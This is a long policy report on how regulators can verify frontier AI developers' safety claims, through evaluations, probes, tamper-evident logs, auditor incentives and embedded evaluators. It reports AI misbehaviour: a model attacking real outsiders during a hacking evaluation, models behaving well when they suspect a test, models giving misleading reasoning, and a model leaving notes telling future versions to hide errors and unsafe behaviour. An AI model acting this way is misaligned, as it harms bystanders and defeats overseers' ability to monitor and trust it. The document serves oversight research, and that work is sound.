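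An incident at UK AISI shows why officials shouldn't ignore bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a test. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise, after wrongly describing them as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a harmless simulation and added facts to the model's notes indicating that the target was a real outsider. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

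Yet when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they gave that answer, although when the researchers used a simpler question, only three showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their behavior. Officials should therefore give little weight to a developer's evidence that its model answers safety questions correctly. They need to see what the model does during long and difficult tasks.

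Good results were also hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 made no attacks in this experiment, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from these results because it recognised the simulation too often. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states that it is in a simulation. A supervisor should also compare tests with records of ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

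### When the written reasoning stops helping

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of cheating or deception. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A model's reasoning can be legible and still mislead a reader. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with arguments that did not support it. For instance, it concluded that whoever ran a software project was an AI, based on a file that a human using AI tools could equally have written. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed similar behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made it seem acceptable. In many of the simulated attacks, the models did not consider real-world harm, so a monitor had nothing to find in their reasoning.

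METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models show far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. A supervisor that simply rewarded developers for reporting few faults could make this problem worse.

The supervisor should ask whether the developer ever trained the model to make its reasoning look better. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding this, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. The supervisor should also ask for the model's full reasoning rather than a summary.

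### Whether tests can rule out a hidden objective

A model could do well in every test because it shares its developers' goals, or because it has a different goal and behaves well while they watch. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that the two kinds of model would produce the same test results, so no amount of behavioural testing can show that a model has no hidden objective. They accept that tests work well for measuring what a model can do.

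They describe an "audit gap" between the access outsiders would need to verify the safety properties in AI laws and the access they normally get. They compare 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and find a particularly wide gap in California's SB 53. They judge whether an outsider could check the claims, not whether a company could comply. SB 53 requires developers to assess and report catastrophic risks, not to prove that their models have no hidden objectives. The gap is therefore most harmful when readers treat a report that found no problems as proof that none exist.

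A related limit affects the hacking claim. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), tests of behaviour show the least that a model can do, but they can show the most it can do only if the model cooperates. A model that fails a task may lack the skill or may be holding back. So one clean success can disprove a claim that a model cannot do something, but even a long series of failures supports that claim only if the developer can defend the assumption that the model was trying. This result is theoretical and doesn't show that today's models often hold back.

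Seth and Sankarapu answer several objections:

- Aviation and medicine accept probabilities instead of certainty, so AI could too. They reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how AI models fail.
- Tools for examining a model's internal workings are too immature. They agree that the tools aren't ready to become a legal requirement, and propose voluntary trials.
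- Evidence from inside the model could give false confidence as easily as tests do. They consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would require three different kinds of internal evidence to agree, and if the trials fail, they would have governments ask developers to prove less.
- Developers could limit what a model is able to do, so that it can't cause much harm whatever its goals are. They reply that this answers a different question, because the law often asks about the model itself.

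The reply to the last objection is the least convincing for a supervisor, because the public needs protection from harm, and a model's goals matter less if it can't reach the internet or change its own safeguards. But officials would then have to check those restrictions, and the 2026 intrusions by agents that were supposed to be isolated show that such restrictions can fail.

### What technical tools add

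A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deceptive answers. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% will flag about 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones in every 100,000. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct, so people would still have to examine each flagged answer.

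Probes can also miss what they are meant to find. Donnelly and colleagues used a modified model that marked its answers when it recognised a test, but rarely mentioned the test in its reasoning. They used these marks to check whether several methods for reading the model's internal activity could detect that recognition. None did so reliably, although the researchers considered this an easy case. A developer that offers a probe result as evidence should therefore show that the probe works on the model in question and for the purpose claimed.

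Outsiders can also study how a model developed. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues that examining only the finished model will not be enough. It wants outsiders to see earlier versions, the rewards the model received in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to benefit from the idea. But the argument is plausible, because a model's bad habit may be easier to see early in training than later.

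Other tools protect the evidence instead of interpreting it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it. If the developer sends the supervisor the latest fingerprint every day, it can't later change or delete an old entry without causing a mismatch that the supervisor can detect. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where outsiders can run an agreed test without seeing or copying the weights. A cryptographic proof could go further and show that a particular model produced a particular result, while keeping the model secret.

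| Tool | What it could add | What it would leave open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and similar methods | Signs of deception or awareness that the answers don't show | Whether the signal means what the developer thinks | Useful in research; unreliable for detecting unspoken awareness |
| Training-run assessment | How a problem arose and what the developer did about it | Problems that left no trace | Possible if the developer opens its records |
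| Tamper-evident log | Proof that nobody changed an entry later | Whether the entry was true, and whether every run has one | The technique is established and could begin soon |
| Secure enclave | A test by outsiders without handing over the weights | Whether it was a good test | Feasible for some analyses of smaller models, but not yet practical for the largest |
| Cryptographic proof of testing | Proof of which model gave which result | Whether it was a good test | Still a research problem for frontier models |

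A supervisor should start with the logs because they solve a common problem and need no scientific breakthrough. But none of these tools would stop a developer from running a weak test. Brundage and colleagues judge that audits strong enough to rule out serious deception by a company are not yet feasible.

### Record what remains unverified

Officials should record the remaining doubts as carefully as the results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, is a good example. It tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and found "no confirmed instances", but it also reported that two of the models often refused to take part in the research. Refusing a task isn't sabotage, but it leaves open whether the model would do the task honestly.

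For the hacking claim, a finding might record that:

- the fingerprint of the tested model matched the one customers use;
- it completed 20 of 200 tasks, so its success rate on tasks of this kind is probably between 7% and 15%;
- officials repeated 50 tasks and got a similar rate, and found no unregistered runs;
- the score was still rising at the largest budget;
- nobody could establish whether the model did its best;
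- the finding expires when the developer changes the model or gives it new tools.

The supervisor can then make the unverified items conditions for the release. Because the score was still rising, the supervisor could limit how long customers may run the model on one task, and keep that limit until the developer has tested the model with a larger budget. Because the model may have held back, the developer could watch for hacking skills in ordinary use and report any success on a task that the model failed in the test.

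## Decide who picks, pays and licenses the auditors

A supervisor with about 20 people per developer can't check every important safety claim thoroughly. Private auditors can do some of the work. An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's claims against non-public evidence and reports a conclusion. Private firms can pay engineers more than a government can, hire them faster, and bring in a biologist for just the month a test needs one.

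In most industries, however, companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports a serious problem may lose the client, and one with a reputation for leniency may gain new ones. Even without a bribe, an auditor may stop looking once the first few results are good. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

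### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran the best experiment on this problem. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in India, ordered factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke. To keep auditors honest, the court barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

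Prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers changed the system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

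- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

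Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust, they reported that 93% of plants complied, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded the limit. They reported 73% of soot and dust readings as just below the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell there. An AI supervisor could likewise check whether safety scores cluster just below a danger threshold.

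The new system reduced false reports of compliance from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work rather than from better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of it, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings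 were genuine.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose sharply when this payment began.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors have the same conflict of interest, and a government could copy random assignment and central payment. Back-checks are harder to copy, even though an AI test is in one way easier to repeat than a smoke reading. The smoke is gone before the second engineer arrives, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for years, so a second team could check the first auditor's scores, the version it tested and the number of runs it reported.

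The second team could not check the auditor's conclusion in the same way. Gujarat limits soot and dust to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so an accurate reading shows whether a plant complies. No such limit exists for the safety of an AI model, so two honest auditors could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model. A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested, and the back-check would then repeat the first team's mistake.

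This makes it risky to pay AI auditors for accuracy. If auditors earned more when their verdict matched a second team's, they would learn to write what most experts expect. An auditor who noticed an unfamiliar danger would lose money by reporting it. A government should therefore tie bonuses only to facts that a second team can confirm, such as scores and version numbers.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. A government might find only three or four firms able to test a frontier model for hacking skills, and one of them might have recently worked for the developer. A lottery among the rest would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient one, but everyone could guess the likely result.

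Finally, the factories had reason to fear a truthful report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. An AI developer that faces a fine of at most $1 million may change very little even if its auditors are honest. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries.

### What American accounting reform left unchanged

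The United States has tried to make auditors more honest without changing who pays them. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This non-profit body decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates those firms and fines them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers.

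Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Listed companies still pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would help against audits that the board can prove were careless or dishonest. It would help less against an auditor who makes every close call in the client's favour, because each decision might look reasonable on its own.

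### How much an audit can prove

One audit of a company can establish much more than another audit of the same company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Most of what the company tells it | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
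| 2: moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents and staff interviews, over several months | That the parts it did not sample are similar, and that the company is not actively deceiving it | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
| 3: high | Every model, all relevant staff and records, and major decisions as the company makes them, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
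| 4: very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections by several separate teams | That nobody has found an unknown way round the checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A Level 1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests but cannot detect deliberate concealment, so passing one is little evidence that a developer is honest. A Level 2 audit can catch a company that reports only its favourable results or ignores its own safety policy, and a supervisor worried about misrepresentation should ask for at least that. Someone who expects the company to cheat whenever it can would not rely even on Level 3 when the stakes are very high.

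An auditor can also assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call one form of this error "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the well-guarded public model while staff use a riskier one internally with access to more tools. A developer that chooses what to audit can cause this error without hiding any documents from the auditor. The regulator should therefore set the scope of the audit, even if it lets the developer choose the auditor.

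The proposed rules on independence become stricter at each level. Level 1 auditors only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At Level 2, staff must wait before moving between auditors and developers, and auditors must earn their income from a range of sources. Level 3 is the first to require that someone other than the developer pay. A government need not wait until then, because central payment requires no new technology. Gujarat used it for auditors who made one-day visits.

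### A small market with few clients

There are so few frontier developers that their auditors can be only so independent. Suppose five developers each buy four Level 2 audits a year at $1 million per audit. The market would be worth $20 million a year, as much as the supervisor in the earlier example would spend on a single developer. An auditor that worked equally for all five would get a fifth of its income from each, and losing one might mean dismissing a fifth of its staff. Auditors could reduce this dependence with grants or other work, such as testing AI systems for hospitals. Working for the developers' business partners would create a similar conflict of interest.

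Overseeing the auditors also costs money. California officials estimated that a state programme to register AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is a quarter to a half of the hypothetical frontier market, although the programme would also cover auditors of ordinary AI systems. The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill.

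### Four ways to arrange audits

| Design | Who picks | Who pays | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires an auditor | Developer | Developer | The auditor goes easy on the developer to keep the contract |
| The regulator assigns an auditor | Regulator, or a lottery | All developers, through a levy | The auditor does the minimum for a fixed fee, or tries to please the regulator |
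| Licensed verifiers compete | Developer, from a government list | Developer | Verifiers compete by being as lenient as their licence allows |
| An insurer assesses the risk | Developer picks the insurer | Developer, through its premium | The insurer ignores losses that it will not have to pay |

Anthropic has proposed a version of the first design. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a framework that the company released in June 2026. Each developer would have to engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in that developer. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with any key claim. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information.

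The freedom to publish is valuable because other experts could then notice a weak review. But the proposal lets the developer choose the evaluator. It is also unclear whether a large fee that the evaluator hopes to earn again next year counts as a financial interest. If it doesn't, the developer could still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one.

### The case for and against licensed verifiers

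Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are private bodies that a government licenses to check developers against publicly set safety goals. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

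Supporters believe IVOs would make up for officials' lack of expertise and for rules that go out of date. IVOs would be closer to the technology, and competition should encourage them to develop better tests and replace outdated ones quickly. An IVO that found a flaw in a standard hacking test could change the test the same week, while an agency might need months of consultation.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the IVOs. IVOs would then compete to give developers what they want, which may be a quick certificate. They could improve their methods in ways that save developers time without getting better at finding dangers. The government could withdraw a lenient IVO's licence, but to recognise a poor audit it would need some of the expertise it had hoped to get from the IVOs.

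The danger is greater if a certificate protects the developer from lawsuits. Suppose a developer expects to pay $200 million in damages for harm caused by a model. The audit might cost only $1 million, but a certificate that blocked those claims would save the developer $200 million and leave the people harmed with nothing. The developer would have a strong reason to seek the most lenient IVO, and little financial reason to fix dangers that the IVO had missed.

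There is a serious argument for giving audited developers some legal benefit. Few may volunteer for a demanding audit if they gain nothing from it, and a developer that follows good practice deserves some credit in court. But this only justifies letting a judge or jury consider the audit, not treating it as decisive. The argument also loses its force once the law makes audits compulsory.

### The laws and bills that use them

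The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make audits compulsory. According to AI Frontiers, the largest frontier developers would have to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Direct reporting would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad finding, but the developer would typically still choose and pay the IVO.

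Connecticut enacted a smaller scheme in spring 2026. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years. Certification will help a company in court without fully shielding it. The pilot is a good opportunity to measure how lenient the auditors are, for example by having a second IVO repeat some of the audits. With so few IVOs, the state could examine each one's work closely.

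The legislative record shows that California's SB 813 became law, although AI Frontiers writes that it failed. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on September 9, 2026, and it is Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill histories in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) give the same date and chapter number. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, announced the signing in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

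AI Frontiers describes a version of the bill that would have shielded developers from injury claims if they met the standards of an accredited private body. That shield did not become law. Under the enacted text, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a victim's lawyer can ask who chose the auditor and what the auditor did not examine.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. A developer therefore can't pay extra for a pass, but an IVO may still worry that an unfavorable assessment will lose it next year's contract.

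The law also does less than supporters of IVOs had wanted. The July version of the bill would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI. Under the final law, the agency must instead consider existing standards, and each IVO proposes its own tests and methods when it applies. California may therefore license organisations to judge AI safety before it has decided how safe an AI model should be.

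A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more broadly. From January 1, 2029, only auditors registered with the state may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), an auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, which would let an investigator consult an old audit after an accident. On September 18, Newsom signed an order that brought some deadlines in both laws forward by about a year.

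Neither of California's new AI auditing laws requires a developer to have an audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could mislead readers into thinking so. OpenAI's support for both bills, reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), is therefore weak evidence of its attitude to strict audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills, arguing that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. A developer that must have yearly audits in Illinois could indeed face duplicate work, though SB 813 tries to limit this by letting companies reuse similar audits where practicable.

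### Insurance and its limits

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge reckless developers more. An auditor paid a fixed fee has less at stake. An insurer could also refuse to cover a new model until the developer improved its safeguards, which would work like a private licence.

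This works best for losses that happen fairly often and that courts can trace to a developer, such as damage from an AI agent that deletes a company's files. The incentive is much weaker for a catastrophe. Suppose an insurer covers a developer's losses up to $5 billion, and a safeguard that costs $20 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard would prevent $500 million in expected damage each year, but it would save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer would have little financial reason to insist on it.

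Raising the limit would help only if insurers could pay, and Anthropic has warned that even the whole industry might not be able to. A government could promise to pay losses above the limit, but taxpayers would then carry the risk that the insurer was supposed to monitor.

Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Even if they all estimate the risk honestly, the developer can buy from the most optimistic one and may get a low premium. And an insurer pays only when someone proves a claim. If a terrorist used a model to plan an attack and nobody found out that the model was involved, the insurer would lose nothing.

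Developers can mislead insurers too. In many places, an insurer can refuse to pay if the developer lied when buying the policy. This adds to the penalty for lying, but it could leave victims unpaid. A law that requires insurance should make the insurer pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

### How to combine the designs

A legislature could combine the most useful parts of these designs by licensing auditors as California does, assigning them by lottery as in Gujarat, and paying them from a levy on all developers. A developer could object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, such as one that also advised a rival, but would have to give written reasons. The supervisor would set the scope of each audit and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. Compulsory insurance could cover the smaller and more frequent losses, and insurers would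 rely on their own inspectors.

The main objection is that the regulator may choose badly. A government that wanted its country's AI companies to succeed could license only lenient auditors, and choosing among them by lottery would not help. An independent board could handle the licensing, and publishing the results of the repeated tests would let outsiders see which auditors often missed problems.

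California's agency could start without a new law, because it must already consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement. It could ask each applicant what share of its income comes from each developer, publish the answers, and refuse to designate an IVO that depends too heavily on one client. In a market of five developers, though, a limit below 20% per developer would exclude every IVO that had no other source of income.

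## Set the terms for evaluators working inside the company

An auditor that sees only the finished model will miss a lot, even if it has no financial tie to the developer. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to allow embedded evaluators, but the agreements that followed differ widely in what evaluators may see and publish.

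### What a test of the finished model misses

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains, but outside testers usually receive only the last one. Apollo Research reasons that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is skilled at acting covertly and its reasoning does not reveal the scheming. An early checkpoint may not yet have that skill, so its scheming may be easier to detect. Apollo accepts that scheming could stay invisible throughout training, in which case earlier checkpoints would not help.

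During training, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI published this itself. If it had not, a tester with access only to the final model would have had no record of the notes.

Tests of the finished model can also come too late, because staff may use a model for weeks before any outsider sees it. In a September post, Apollo Research argued that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

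Outside testers also work on the developer's terms. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model through OpenAI's online interface and received written answers to a questionnaire. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post, so readers can't tell whether those teams softened it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, but that UK AISI could not properly test the final version.

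An embedded evaluator could test such a fix the day engineers made it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR proposes to investigate incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. This could help METR tell a single failure from a wider problem.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

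OpenAI first tried a small version of this from July 21 to August 11, 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

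METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected safeguards in regular use, but they had not verified the fixes, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's claim. The review covered only the version of the system in place by July 21, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the review.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators could not disclose those redactions independently, though they expected later evaluations to be more transparent. There was good reason to publish only a summary, since a full list of weaknesses might help an attacker. The restriction on disclosing redactions is harder to defend, because evaluators can tell readers that something is missing without revealing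 what it is.

Anthropic had allowed a similar exercise earlier in the year. METR reported in March that one of its staff members had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had also found several new weaknesses. The two exercises suggest that a skilled outsider can find problems within three weeks that the company's own staff have missed. They covered different systems, so they don't show which company monitors its agents better.

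### The autumn agreements

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would admit them too and give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third level adds employee-like access. METR is at the third level, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the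 consulting company Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

The terms for Anthropic in the two tables below come from Reuters, Tom's Guide and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The terms for OpenAI come mainly from UA.News, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). "Not reported" means none of these sources gives the term, though a contract may specify it.

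| Agreement | Scope | Size and duration | Access to code, checkpoints and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; duration not reported | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report | Not reported | More limited than METR's |
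| Anthropic and Accenture | Model evaluations, attacks on models, and whether models behave as intended | Not reported | More limited than METR's at this stage |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about whether models covertly resist their developers | Six people for four months | Relevant code and data, selected models and checkpoints, and staff whom OpenAI approves |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a review of monitoring may follow | Not reported | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run; staff access not reported |
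| OpenAI and Transluce | Alignment and safeguards, the general subject of all four | Not reported | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves beforehand |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not reported | "Deep access" to models and systems, which nobody has defined |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards.

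| Agreement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can redact | Can the evaluator disclose a redaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR, from donations | Anthropic | Anthropic, in narrow categories set in advance | Yes, and it can object publicly |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Not reported | Anthropic | Anthropic must approve publication | Not reported |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported |
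| OpenAI and Apollo | Not reported; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | OpenAI | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including how it affects the conclusions |
| OpenAI and METR | METR, from donations | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI with Transluce and with Goodfire | Not reported | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported |

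Both companies chose their evaluators. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the team. Whether Anthropic does so is not reported.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Accenture's and Goodfire's arrangements may make models safer,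 but a supervisor should not treat either as an independent check.

### How the terms compare with the promises

Anthropic's terms for METR come close to what Amodei promised. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic's terms for SecureBio are much narrower, and it says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage.

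OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read staff messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with doubts about a test would probably keep them private rather than have OpenAI involved.

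Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. This is fair because one engineer's account may be wrong. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thinks they don't meet Altman's commitment. He adds that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the September promise.

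OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

A narrow scope may also let the evaluators finish the work. Apollo has six people for four months to cover four claims, or six person-months per claim. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case took about four person-months in total. In principles published on September 30, Apollo favoured assessments that address specific claims and publish their results. But a day earlier it had argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It accepted less from OpenAI and called the pilot an ambitious first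 step towards broader rights.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that METR's broader remit at Anthropic may be too much for six people, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that size to use most of its capacity keeping up with the documents, and would judge Anthropic by whether it admits more evaluators as its models improve. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. Three researchers spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues warn in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that such tools need evaluation themselves.

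### Why companies limit access

Developers worry that evaluators could take their secrets to a rival. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, although it says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps its embedded team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical.

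The concern is legitimate, but a trade secret can also be evidence about safety. For example, a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator who couldn't see the architecture might notice that the written reasoning had become less useful, but would not know why.

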